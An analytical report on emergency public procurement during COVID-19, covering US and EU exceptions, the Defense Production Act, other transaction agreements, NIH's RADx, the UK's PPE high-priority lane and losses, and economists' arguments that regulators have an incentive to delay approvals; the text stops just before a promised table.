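Shortages of swabs, chemicals and protective equipment held back many countries in early 2020, and governments had to buy more. Procurement law is designed to make public buying slow, but American and European law had for years included exceptions that let officials buy within days.

### Why public buying takes months

Officials who buy for a government spend other people's money, so procurement rules are meant to stop them from overpaying or favouring friends. The rules usually require officials to advertise the purchase, let suppliers compete, check that the winner can deliver and give the losing bidders a chance to object.

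In 2020 the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most American federal contracts, generally required an agency to announce a large purchase 15 days before inviting bids and to allow at least 30 days for bidding. Officials then scored the bids and checked that the winner was "responsible", meaning that it had the money, capacity and record to do the job. A losing bidder could protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to rule, and a prompt protest normally halts the contract until then. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) cites a median of about nine months from invitation to award for 129 weapons contracts, ranging from under a month to more than four years. Masks are simpler to buy than weapons, so nine months probably overstates the time needed to buy medical supplies.

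The EU's 2014 procurement directive sets minimum periods for suppliers to apply or bid for large contracts. Any supplier may bid in an open procedure. In a restricted procedure, suppliers first ask to take part, and only those the buyer selects may bid. In urgent cases, buyers can shorten these periods in both procedures. They normally wait at least ten days between choosing a winner and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can challenge the decision in court.

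| Procedure | Minimum time for suppliers to respond |
|---|---|
| US, ordinary large contract | 45 days (15 days' notice, then 30 to bid) |
| US, urgency exception | None |
| EU, open | 35 days |
| EU, open, accelerated | 15 days |
| EU, restricted | 60 days (30, then 30) |
| EU, restricted, accelerated | 25 days (15, then 10) |
| EU, negotiated without publication | None |

### The exceptions available in January 2020

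The main American exception applies when an agency's need is of "unusual and compelling urgency" and the government would suffer serious injury if it could not limit the number of bidders. The agency must still approach as many suppliers as practicable and justify its choice in writing, but it can do the latter after signing the contract. The contract can normally last no more than a year. A contracting officer can use this exception without a declaration of emergency, so HHS could have used it in January.

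Other flexibilities did depend on a declaration. After President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, two purchasing limits rose for agencies responding to it. The limit for buying goods with almost no formality went from $10,000 to $20,000, and the limit for using simplified procedures went from $250,000 to $750,000. The Department of Homeland Security issued a memorandum on the higher limits four days later.

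The European counterpart is Article 32(2)(c) of the directive, the negotiated procedure without publication. The European Commission (2020) explained how to use it in guidance of 1 April. Buyers may negotiate directly with suppliers, with no notice, no time limit and no minimum number of candidates. They may go straight to one chosen company only if no other can deliver in time. Buyers may use the procedure only if they could not have foreseen the event, the event caused the urgency, even the shortened deadlines are too long, and the contract is a stopgap until an ordinary one can replace it.

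A government that ignored warnings has difficulty using the EU's emergency exception, because the event must be unforeseeable and the buyer must not have caused the urgency. Under American law, too, poor planning does not justify skipping competition. The Commission settled the point for the first wave by stating that no public buyer could have foreseen hospitals' specific needs. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a second wave. The UK, still bound by EU procurement law in 2020, relied on the same exception for its direct awards.

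### Buying that started in March

*U.S. 'wasted' two months before preparing for the coronavirus pandemic* (Salt Lake Tribune, 2020) presents an Associated Press review of federal contracts that examined when the United States began buying in bulk. HHS announced on 4 March that it intended to buy 500 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out about 95 percent of airborne particles, over 18 months. It placed its first order, for $4.8 million, with 3M on 12 March and a second, for $173 million, on 21 March.

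HHS therefore took eight days to go from announcing its intention to placing a first order, but 33 days had already passed between Azar's determination of a public health emergency on 31 January and that announcement. If HHS had advertised for respirators on 4 February, when Azar opened the emergency exception for tests, the standard 45 days would have ended on 20 March, one day before it placed the $173 million order. Officials would still have had to score the bids, but the comparison suggests that the late start delayed the purchase at least as much as the full competitive procedure would have. The higher purchase thresholds made no difference to an order of that size.

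HHS may have had too little uncommitted money for a purchase on this scale in February, which would excuse the delay better than purchasing procedure does. The White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion on 24 February, and Congress passed $8.3 billion on 5 March, a week before the first order. But the administration chose when to ask, and in February its officials were still describing the risk as low. On 7 February the Secretary of State announced that the government had flown nearly 18 tons of donated masks and other supplies to China. HHS did not answer the Associated Press's questions about why it waited.

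An earlier order would have secured an earlier place in the queue but might not have brought in many masks. The federal stockpile held about 13 million N95 respirators, and an HHS official told Congress in March that the country would need 3.5 billion. China, which made much of the world's supply, was keeping its output for domestic use. The 3M contracts did not require deliveries to begin until the end of April, about 40 days after the larger order. With the same lead time, an order on 4 February would have brought the first deliveries in mid-March, as hospitals in New York, Seattle and New Orleans were reporting a surge of patients.

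The European Commission opened its first joint call for tenders for protective equipment at about the same time, on 28 February, under a 2014 agreement with member states, and opened others in mid-March. Joint buying was meant to prevent the kind of competition seen in the United States, where governors complained of bidding against one another and against federal agencies for the same ventilators.

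The Commission's guidance came almost five weeks after that first call and did not change the law. It may still have been useful, because an official who wrongly skips competition risks having a court cancel the contract. The guidance said buyers could telephone suppliers, hire agents or send staff to countries with stock. It also warned that with demand so high and supply chains broken, even the fastest procedure might not produce any goods.

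Procurement law therefore explains little of the delay in ordering protective equipment on either side of the Atlantic. Administrative capacity may explain more, at least in the United States. Senior HHS contracting officials told GAO that they had too few staff, with too little expertise, to handle the demands of the pandemic. An exception lets an agency skip steps, but its staff still have to find a supplier and negotiate the contract.

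Once officials decided to buy, they used the exceptions heavily. According to a JD Supra summary of a GAO report, federal agencies had committed about $16.9 billion to COVID-19 contracts by 31 May 2020. In April, HHS signed five testing contracts worth $1.8 billion without competition, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General report *The Assistant Secretary for Administration Awarded and Managed Five Sole Source Contracts*.

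In their hurry, agencies bought from suppliers that were new to the government. PRAC's *Observations* (2021), a report by the committee of inspectors general that oversaw pandemic spending, found that first-time federal contractors received $4.4 billion in the 2020 fiscal year. Agencies withdrew $128 million from such contractors in the same period, or about 3 percent. That percentage is a poor measure of failure, because an agency may withdraw money when its needs change, and a supplier may deliver bad goods and still be paid. Contracting officials told GAO that new vendors and short deadlines were among their main difficulties.

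### The Defense Production Act

A buyer with a signed contract may still have to wait behind other customers. The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, lets the federal government attach a priority rating to an order, which requires the company to fill it before unrated ones. It also lets the government pay companies to expand production. A 2012 executive order had already given the HHS Secretary the power to rate orders for health supplies, but only for programmes found in writing to serve national defence.

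For nearly a month, Trump resisted calls from governors to use the Act, saying companies were doing enough on their own. In late March he said he would use it to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had already announced it would do. On 2 April he threatened 3M with an order and said he would extend the Act to more ventilator makers.

A priority rating changes who gets the goods first, so it is most useful when goods exist and the government is far back in the queue. It helps less when factory capacity is the limit. Philips, whose subsidiary had a 2019 contract for 10,000 stockpile ventilators, planned to double its American output to 2,000 a week by the end of May 2020, but it did not expect to deliver the first of the stockpile model until August. The Act also lets the US government demand information from companies, a power it later used on AI developers.

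### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a US government agreement that is not a standard procurement contract and is exempt from most procurement rules. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) traces the idea to the 1958 law that founded NASA and reports that the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, used OTAs from 1989. Any agency can sign procurement contracts, but an agency needs specific permission from Congress to use OTAs.

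In 2020 the Defense Department had the broadest authority to sign other transaction agreements, covering research, prototypes and production. Within HHS, the preparedness office could sign them for advanced research on products such as vaccines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could sign them for certain research. The Transportation Security Administration and a few other parts of Homeland Security also had the authority.

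The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply to an other transaction agreement (OTA), so the two sides negotiate the terms from scratch. A company can avoid setting up the special accounting system that many federal contracts require and can bargain over who owns any inventions. Congress attached conditions to the Defense Department's use of OTAs. A prototype agreement had to involve a company new to defence work, a small business or a non-profit research institution, unless the company shared the costs or a senior official approved the agreement. Agreements above $500 million needed an under secretary's approval and 30 days' advance notice to Congress. The CARES Act of March 2020 let lower-ranking officials approve large agreements and let the department notify Congress after signing.

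GAO found that the Defense Department, HHS and Homeland Security committed at least $12.5 billion through COVID-19 other transaction agreements (OTAs) between March 2020 and March 2021. This was 23 percent of their COVID-19 spending through OTAs and contracts. In fiscal year 2019, OTAs made up 2 percent of the departments' total spending through OTAs and contracts. Seven vaccine agreements accounted for $8.9 billion of the COVID-19 OTA spending. Officials gave speed as one of their main reasons for using OTAs, and GAO's figures on award times seem at first to support them.

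| Type of award | Number | Range | Median time to award |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine OTAs | 6 | 27 days to about 8 months | 54 days |
| Earlier Defense Department prototype OTAs | 11 | 45 days to about a year | Nearly 10 months |
| Weapons contracts under ordinary rules | 129 | Under a month to over 4 years | About 9 months |

In small, non-random samples from ordinary times, OTAs were no faster than contracts. The vaccine agreements were fast partly because officials treated them as urgent, and partly because four of the seven built on an umbrella agreement that the Army had signed in 2016, so much of the negotiating was already done. Three companies also started work before the Army had settled terms such as total cost. Moderna received $5.3 billion for its vaccine through ordinary procurement contracts, so the government did not need an OTA to fund vaccine development.

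A smaller agreement is the clearest case for OTAs. In February 2020, a Homeland Security office agreed to a $23 million OTA for screening at airports and ports within a day of receiving the request. The contractor started work on a verbal agreement and signed the written one 24 days later. The office's authority had few restrictions, and its officials had decided to act.

### RADx, a fast programme that used ordinary contracts

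NIH's Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics programme (RADx), set up to get new COVID-19 tests to market, shows how fast an agency could move once it had money. In mid-April 2020, US testing was stuck at about 150,000 tests a day, according to *The Role of CoLab and GAITS in Enabling the RADx Tech Program*. Two senators proposed a contest modelled on the television show *Shark Tank*, in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. Congress gave NIH $1.5 billion on 24 April, and NIH opened applications five days later, according to *Rapid Scaling Up of Covid-19 Diagnostic Testing in the United States* (Tromberg, Schwetz and colleagues, 2020). Tromberg led the programme's main branch, RADx Tech, which received $500 million.

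RADx Tech funded tests in stages. In an intensive review, experts questioned each promising applicant for a week or two, and those that passed got enough money to have their test independently checked. Only tests that did well got money for clinical studies and manufacturing. Reviewing applications took 35 days instead of the usual four to six months, according to *Our Initiatives*, a page by CIMIT, the centre that coordinated the programme. NIH's *RADx Tech* (2024) reports that of 1,042 proposals, 242 reached the intensive review, 68 got money for checking and 50 got money for deployment.

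| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2020 | Congress provides the money |
| 29 April 2020 | NIH opens applications |
| Late June 2020 | 27 projects have passed the expert review |
| By early July 2020 | FDA authorizes the first RADx test |
| 31 July 2020 | NIH gives seven companies $248.7 million to scale up |
| 2 September 2020 | NIH gives nine more companies $129.3 million |
| December 2020 | FDA authorizes the first non-prescription home test |

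NIH credits flexible funding for part of this speed, yet the programme's manufacturing money went out largely through contracts. Walsh, Hosoi and colleagues, who helped companies scale up, describe grants for the checking stage and commercial contracts for manufacturing (*The RADx Tech Deployment Core*, 2021). For example, NIH signed a $13 million letter contract with the laboratory company Helix on 29 July 2020 without competition, citing the urgency exception (ProPublica's database of federal purchases, *Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx) Advanced Technologies Platform*). A letter contract lets work start before the two sides have agreed every term, and NIH and Helix agreed the rest by 1 September. Oasis Diagnostics got a similar contract in January 2021, which the parties finalised in 39 days (ProPublica's *Award a Letter Contract for RADx Tech*).

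NIH did use OTAs in another branch of RADx, which supported testing in underserved communities. An NIH notice for awards in 2021 says that OTAs would help the agency work with private organizations that had little experience of federal grants. The manufacturing side of RADx is better evidence for the exception that ordinary procurement law already contained before the pandemic.

NIH reports that by April 2023 the programme had produced 55 EUAs and the capacity for more than 7.8 billion tests and test products. CIMIT describes nearly the same number as tests delivered, but NIH's wording is safer. About half of the added capacity came from authorizing existing products faster. Under a later scheme, NIH checked tests that companies already sold abroad, so that the FDA could authorize them within days of receiving the data.

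RADx came too late to affect the first wave. Congress provided the money 15 weeks after the virus's genome was published. American laboratories could already run between 520,000 and 823,000 tests a day by mid-July, before NIH had announced any manufacturing awards. The programme also faced shortages that money did not solve. Walsh and colleagues found it hard to get suppliers to respond without a defence priority rating or at least a government email address.

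### What the public gives up

The strongest complaint about OTAs concerns transparency. GAO found that agencies had failed to properly identify at least $1.6 billion of the $12.5 billion in the federal procurement database. A further $7.2 billion appeared there as payments to a single firm, Advanced Technology International, which manages consortia, groups of companies and universities that compete for agreements on a subject such as medical defence. The Army chose the winners. Five drug companies got nearly all of the money, but the database did not name them. Advanced Technology International kept about 0.12 percent of the $7.2 billion, or roughly $9 million.

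The firm replied that the data exaggerated its role and that its own websites gave some information on who received what. Officials said the consortia gave them a ready pool of suppliers and shorter negotiations, and the five agreements made through the medical defence consortium took 45 days on average. GAO wanted the database to show who did the work and agencies to guard against managers influencing decisions that belong to officials, but it did not object to using consortia. The agencies accepted 11 of its 14 recommendations.

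Critics also worry about price, because a company with an OTA does not have to certify its costs as it often would under a large contract without competition. Pfizer's vaccine allows a rough check. The Army committed $2.03 billion for the first 100 million doses under an OTA and $4 billion for another 200 million under ordinary contracts, about $20 a dose in both cases. The type of agreement evidently did not change the price much, although the first deal may have set the starting point for the second. The cost of making the doses cannot be worked out from these prices.

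The loss of public rights is harder to measure. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the government gets a licence to inventions that its grants and contracts pay for, and it can have them licensed to others if the owner fails to make them available. The Act does not apply automatically to OTAs, so the public's rights depend on what officials negotiate. HHS let AstraZeneca start work on its vaccine before settling what intellectual property rights the government would receive. Officials say that many biomedical companies would refuse standard terms, and that custom terms brought in firms such as Fitbit, which joined an Army project on wearable devices to detect COVID-19.

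This reply is weaker for NIH's more recent agreements. *Gaps in NIH's Oversight Put Millions in Funding for Other Transactions* (2025), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that 115 of the 142 organizations that received OTAs in 2022 and 2023 had received traditional HHS funding in the previous ten years. Auditors examined 15 agreements and found 12 not fully justified. In several, NIH had cited the need to attract newcomers and then chosen an established recipient. The auditors picked the 15 deliberately, so the proportion may not hold for all of NIH's agreements.

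NIH's annual spending on OTAs rose from just under $900 million in 2020 to $1.9 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Secretary told his department to make OTAs a default route for buying software, and in April an executive order directed the department to prefer OTAs and commercial purchases across defence buying. The administration also began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation that spring. The March and April orders encourage officials to use a power they already have, but only Congress can extend that power to an agency that lacks it.

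## What the UK paid for waiving competition

Between March and June 2020 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care used an exception in procurement law to buy about £8.6 billion of personal protective equipment (PPE) without competition. The department also fast-tracked some suppliers, published most of its contracts late and ran weak checks on sellers, although the exception required none of this.

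### Regulation 32

The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 implemented the EU's procurement directive in UK law. An open competition under these regulations generally takes at least 40 to 65 days.

Regulation 32(2)(c) lets a public body skip that process and make a direct award, a contract given without competition. Its conditions match those of the European exception, including the rule that the buyer must not have caused the urgency. Even then, buyers may use it only as far as "strictly necessary". Goudie (2021), in *Direct Award of Contract*, notes that a High Court judge called it a departure from the normal requirement of open competition.

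Parliament did not need to pass a new law in 2020. On 26 March Forbes Solicitors pointed public bodies to the regulation in *Public contracts options when responding to Covid19* (2020), assuming they probably knew about it. That month the Cabinet Office, which sets procurement policy, issued a note telling buyers to keep proper records and to publish a notice of each direct award within 30 days, as in ordinary times.

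The fullest account of what followed is the *Module 5 Report*, which Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published on 14 July 2026. She accepts that officials had to use direct awards, but shows that slow decisions before the pandemic had made the shortage worse. In June 2019 government advisers recommended buying 20 million gowns for the national stockpile. The board responsible discussed this in October and started buying in February 2020, and delivery followed that month. The decision took eight months because several bodies had to agree and met too rarely.

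Officials also lost time after the virus arrived. On 31 January 2020 the company that supplies the NHS in England activated its emergency contracts, but the suppliers could not deliver as world supply chains collapsed. The department signed its first pandemic PPE contract on 22 March, 51 days later. An accelerated competition, with 15 days for bids and ten for challenges, would have fitted into those 51 days, although its winners might also have failed to deliver. Advance agreements sped up the first ventilator purchases. On 4 March the supply company asked for ventilators from suppliers with whom it had already agreed terms, and it placed the first contracts five days later, but it had largely exhausted that route by 12 March.

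### How an offer reached the high-priority lane

On 23 March Cabinet Office officials warned against a public appeal for PPE unless the government had a proper system for sorting the replies. Ministers went ahead. An online portal opened on 30 March, and Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, made the appeal on 10 April. Over about 15 weeks, some 15,000 suppliers sent about 25,000 offers.

Eight teams handled each offer in sequence, at first using a single spreadsheet that grew to about 1.4 million pieces of information. On one day in May, officials were assessing 6,063 offers, another 2,400 were waiting, and only three were close to a contract.

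Some suppliers wrote directly to ministers, MPs, peers or senior officials. The recipients, whom procurement staff called referrers, forwarded the offers and often followed up on them. In March Emily Lawson, a senior NHS England official, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a dedicated mailbox. This became the high-priority lane, also called the VIP lane, which operated until May. Hallett says in her statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that ministers had put officials under intense pressure to show that they were managing offers properly.

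Offers in the lane went to a separate team, which aimed to contact suppliers within 24 hours and sorted their offers by less demanding criteria than other suppliers faced. Each supplier got its own caseworker. Many offers were incomplete, and the caseworker's feedback gave the supplier a chance to fix problems. The offers then went through the same technical checks, due diligence and final approval as any others. Finance officials, not ministers, approved the contracts.

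The early stages mattered because, under the guidance given to staff, offers more than two weeks old were generally not credible, and an ordinary offer could go out of date while it waited. The lane also had more staff for its size. At the peak, 38 of the 508 people in the PPE buying operation (7 percent) worked on the lane, which handled under 3 percent of suppliers. According to an internal update in April, work on VIP offers was obstructing better opportunities with larger manufacturers.

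Officials assumed that a credible referrer meant a credible offer. Of 33 referrers who gave the Inquiry relevant evidence, nearly two-thirds had not checked the supplier. Max Cairnduff, who ran the lane's team from April, suggested in an email that officials should favour a VIP offer over an otherwise equal one. The technical team rejected the idea, and Cairnduff told the Inquiry that he had been wrong.

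Meller Designs, a fashion company, won seven contracts worth about £164 million after its owner, David Meller, contacted the cabinet minister Michael Gove. Meller was a friend of Gove and had donated to his 2016 leadership campaign. He emailed Gove's office on 19 March, wrote again when officials did not reply, and spoke to Gove and another minister on 26 March. Procurement documents described the offer as a "VIP" request. Gove told the Inquiry that he had no influence over awards, and Hallett found no evidence of corruption or cronyism by ministers or officials in any final decision to award a contract.

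She did find that the system favoured people with connections to the government. Of the 36 referrers whose offers succeeded, 15 had a link to the governing Conservative Party and none to any other party. Opposition politicians also used the lane. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour shadow minister, referred about 20 suppliers, and officials rejected them all as unsuitable.

### Better offers or better treatment

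Suppliers in the lane were about 12 times as likely to win a contract as those outside it. The comparison below uses the department's data as Hallett reports them, with averages and some percentages calculated from her totals.

| | High-priority lane | Other offers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers offering PPE | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (13%) | 160 (1%) |
| Contracts | 117 | 257 |
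| Total value | £4.2 billion | £4.4 billion |
| Average contract | £36 million | £17 million |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a quality fault after all checks | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

If the lane's suppliers had succeeded at the ordinary rate, about five would have won contracts instead of 54. Chris Hall, a manager in the buying team, told the Inquiry that the lane's offers were better, larger and more credible. The average contract value supports his claim about size. If he was also right about quality, the lane's special treatment explains only part of the gap.

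The contracts' later performance helps test whether officials held all offers to the same standard. If they did, contracts from the lane should have turned out about as well as the rest. If weaker offers got through more easily there, its contracts should have turned out worse, even if the lane's offers were better on average. The lane's contracts did have more faults, and their average price was higher for every type of PPE in the department's data. They also relied more on intermediaries, which tend to add cost.

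This evidence suggests that better treatment is part of the explanation, but not how large a part. The lane ran during the worst weeks of the market, when any buyer would have paid more. The price comparison covers only 262 contracts and does not account for differences in specification and delivery date. For 9 percent of lane contracts and 23 percent of the others, the data do not record whether the seller was a manufacturer.

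The government's testing programme had its own priority mailbox. Offers sent there succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for offers sent to other mailboxes. Officials said every offer went through the same scientific evaluation, but no witness could explain why a politician's referral should make a test more credible.

### What the government lost

The UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland spent about £14.9 billion on PPE, of which the UK government wrote off £9.9 billion in unused equipment. The department classed 3.86 billion items as unfit to send out. It did not finish checking disputed deliveries until June 2023, so even equipment that eventually passed could not reach hospitals when they needed it.

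Waiving competition does not explain most of this loss. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also made direct awards, and they wrote off far less. Scotland wrote off about £8 million of healthcare equipment after spending £446 million on PPE, and Wales about £18 million after spending £385 million. Northern Ireland wrote off about £16 million after spending £419 million, although its auditor warned in 2023 that another £43 million of PPE might expire unused. Hallett cautions that the four governments collected data too differently for direct comparison, and the three devolved governments bought on a much smaller scale, but the gap is too wide for direct awards alone to explain.

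The high-priority lane cannot account for the whole write-off either, because the department's purchases through it totalled £4.2 billion, less than half of the amount written off.

A larger cause was that nobody knew how much PPE hospitals already had, so the department bought as if they had none and relied on models and estimates until May. Separate teams bought from Chinese factories, British manufacturers and other suppliers without an adequate system to coordinate them, and two of the teams sometimes bid against each other. Much of the surplus was also bought as insurance against a worse epidemic. Hallett thinks that it was better to have too much than too little, but that better data would have reduced the waste.

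Price controls were weak as well. The Treasury asked the department to make reasonable attempts to pay no more than 25 percent above the average price at the time. Officials calculated that average from prices over a two-week period, so the ceiling rose with the market. If every purchase had been made at the limit, the ceiling would have risen by a quarter each fortnight and almost quadrupled in 12 weeks (1.25^6 ≈ 3.8). Staff also had trouble matching the averages to the equipment on offer.

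The department estimates that it lost £256 million to fraud, about 3 percent of what it spent on PPE contracts in those months. By December 2024 it had recovered £63 million. Its anti-fraud unit had ten people and no formal role in buying, and it had no effective strategy until 1 June 2020, when supplies had already stabilised.

The department missed the 30-day deadline for publishing details of 504 (94 percent) of the 535 PPE contracts it awarded directly up to 7 October 2020. Officials had to piece the information together by hand from emails and spreadsheets in several departments. Campaigners sometimes had to file freedom of information requests or threaten to sue before details came out.

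By 31 July 2020 the government had awarded over 8,600 pandemic contracts worth £18.0 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The auditors found that officials had not adequately documented why they chose some suppliers or how they handled possible conflicts of interest. Some suppliers had started work before they had a contract.

### Courts and recoveries

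In 2022 the High Court ruled that the high-priority lane was unlawful because it breached the requirement to treat offers equally. The campaign group Good Law Project was one of the claimants. The lane had closed well over a year earlier, so the ruling could not help suppliers who had waited in the ordinary queue.

In October 2025 the High Court ruled in a second case, ordering PPE Medpro, which had two contracts to supply PPE, to repay about £122 million for surgical gowns that did not meet the terms of its contract. The judgment concerned breach of contract, not fraud. Hallett has withheld her findings on the company to avoid prejudicing possible criminal proceedings.

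The government will probably recover little of the rest. In December 2025 Tom Hayhoe, the Treasury's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, reported that legal claims worth £325 million against PPE suppliers were still in progress and that the government might recover another £95 million. Together, these are about 4 percent of the write-off. He also backed the department's plan to drop claims worth £762 million, some possibly involving fraud, because they had little chance of success.

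Criminal cases have been rarer still. The Serious Fraud Office received 195 referrals about PPE and test kits and has prosecuted nobody. The Crown Prosecution Service knew of only one investigation into PPE purchasing in England and Wales, the one into PPE Medpro. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition's *Covid-19 Inquiry reveals scale of UK pandemic PPE procurement failure* (2026) criticises a "near-total lack of accountability". Weak enforcement may explain the low number of cases, but so may the missing records, since investigators need evidence of what officials and suppliers agreed.

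### What speed required

Officials had good reason to hurry. On 19 March 2020 the Cabinet Office calculated that England would run out of aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks. In April Scotland's national store held less than a day's supply of long-sleeved gowns. Prices were rising daily, sometimes hourly, and a buyer who paused to compare bids could lose the goods to another country. Hallett concludes that the government eventually obtained equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded. In a reply to Parliament, the government called buying at speed "critical" and pointed out that the auditors had recognised the extreme urgency (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

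All this justifies direct awards, but it is a weaker defence of the other choices. Shilson-Thomas (2020), a researcher at the think tank Reform, made this distinction in *Reform Responds to National Audit Office Covid-19 Procurement Report*, arguing that the government was right to buy faster but had "no grounds to skimp on transparency".

Officials could not read 25,000 offers in order of arrival, but they could have ranked them by quantity, price, delivery date and whether the seller made the goods, without asking who had sent them. Defenders of the lane say that referrers were disrupting everyone else's work and that a separate team contained the problem, but officials could have sent every supplier the same reply directing it to the portal. Northern Ireland sorted offers in the same way whatever their source and reported no difficulty with the numbers, although it dealt with far fewer.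 Neither Hallett nor her expert witness on procurement found an equivalent of the lane in the other UK nations, and the expert found none in any other country.

Publishing contracts took staff time, and Hallett accepts that delay was understandable in the early days. It became harder to excuse as the market calmed. In Northern Ireland, the central buying body missed the publication deadline for only seven of its 48 direct awards. A short note on why an official chose a supplier would have taken even less time, because the official had to make that judgment anyway.

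Better checks on suppliers would have taken some extra time. Staff generally had 24 to 48 hours for due diligence, and from April only four hours for promising offers. Wales tested samples for compliance before it awarded a contract, but sorting offers there took up to ten days at the busiest times. Some checks were much quicker. From May, the National Crime Agency checked 6,269 companies against its fraud intelligence database and warned the department about 40, so such a check would have held up fewer than one supplier in 150 for a closer look. The department had signed its first pandemic PPE contract more than five weeks before those checks began.

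## Why regulators may prefer delay

Investigators could work out what the UK lost by buying protective equipment in a hurry because they could examine the contracts and count the unusable gowns. Nobody keeps a similar record of people who go without a test or drug that a regulator has held back. Some economists argue that this difference gives regulators a lasting incentive to delay, and cite the FDA's handling of COVID-19 tests as an example.

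### The invisible graveyard

A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by delaying something useful. When a child dies from a new drug's side effects, reporters interview the parents, and the officials who approved the drug may face a congressional hearing. But parents whose child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured probably never learn that the drug exists. Errors of approval also tend to correct themselves, because bad outcomes lead to complaints and investigations, while errors of delay lead to neither. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay critical of the agency, makes this argument in full.

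Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that people who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". During the pandemic he made the same criticism about tests. In Reason's *The FDA and CDC's Coronavirus Response Is a 'Failure of Historic Proportions'*, he faulted the FDA for refusing to allow testing at home.

Some FDA officials have described the same pressure. In 1974 FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt told senators that the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. The political scientist Seidman quotes this testimony in a 1977 article, *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, but adds that the FDA seems to have approved one drug, L-dopa, partly because Congress took an interest.

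Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, led its review of a new form of human insulin. The average review then took more than two and a half years, but his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller is a long-standing critic of the agency, and his story concerns one supervisor, but it is direct testimony that fear of blame delayed a decision.

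### Peltzman and his critics

In 1973, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known early attempt to measure the harm done by regulatory caution. He studied the drug amendments that Congress passed in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug off the American market. The amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's agreement before testing it on people.

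According to Seidman, Peltzman first asked whether doctors had wasted money on useless drugs before 1962. If they had, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they found out. He compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded there had been little waste to prevent. He then estimated the harm the amendments had done. The number of new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold, had fallen from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70.

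| Effect of the 1962 amendments | Peltzman's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | $100 million gain |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | $300–400 million loss |
| Less competition, so higher prices | $50 million loss |
| Net effect | $250–350 million loss |

These figures measure value to consumers, which Peltzman inferred from what people bought, and do not count deaths. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) nevertheless presented the $300–400 million as a net cost in preventable sickness and death. Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He thought the amendments had so far neither prevented much harm nor blocked any extraordinary treatment. But he also thought the country would probably do better to accept more risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances.

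The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important ones had stayed stable. The first point was weak, because Peltzman's model already allowed for the earlier trend. He answered the second by saying that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of it showed a significant shift.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, raised a more serious objection. He said doctors often prescribed drugs that they should hardly use at all, so sales could not show a drug's worth. If doctors kept prescribing useless drugs for four years, demand would stay steady and Peltzman's method would show no waste. Economists also disputed the study in print, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. An economist on the staff of a government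 review panel concluded that the evidence was not enough to determine the amendments' overall effect.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He concluded that Britain had gained from earlier access and suffered little extra harm. An FDA director conceded in 1974 that some drugs sold only abroad would be improvements. But Wardell's best-known estimate, that the late arrival of one heart drug caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, has less support. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call it plausible but say that he used no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no attempt to replicate it.

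Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that accelerating the approval of COVID-19 vaccines had unprecedented net benefits. He still put the cost of the remaining delay at around a trillion dollars, in a passage that Healthcare Economist quotes. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) highlights his point that people who cannot get an approved product often turn to untested substitutes. Delay can therefore expose people to unsafe products as well as deprive them of good ones. However, Marginal Revolution's *How many lives will be saved if the FDA had moved faster?* (2020) notes that supplies such as freezers were still arriving, so a vaccine approved earlier might have reached people more slowly at first.

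### A threshold for approval

A simple model shows how fear of blame could change decisions. Suppose a product works with probability *p*, and approving it brings a benefit *B* if it works and causes a harm *H* if it does not. Approval is right when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). If benefit and harm are equal, the regulator should approve anything more likely than not to work.

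If the regulator counts each unit of harm *w* times, because it is blamed for harm but not for lost benefit, the approval threshold rises to *wH*/(*B* + *wH*). When benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 0.5 for a *w* of 1 and 0.9 for a *w* of 9. If both are 100 and a product has an 80 percent chance of working, approving it is worth 60 on average (80 − 20), but a regulator with a *w* of 9 would hold it back.

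Regulators can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a trial lasting *t* days would show for certain whether the product works, and each day of waiting reduces the benefit of a working product by *c*. Approving now is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Waiting is worth *p*(*B* − *ct*), because the regulator avoids the harm but loses some of the benefit. Waiting is better only if *t* is less than (1 − *p*)*H*/(*pc*).

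The table uses the same product, with *c* equal to 1 a day.

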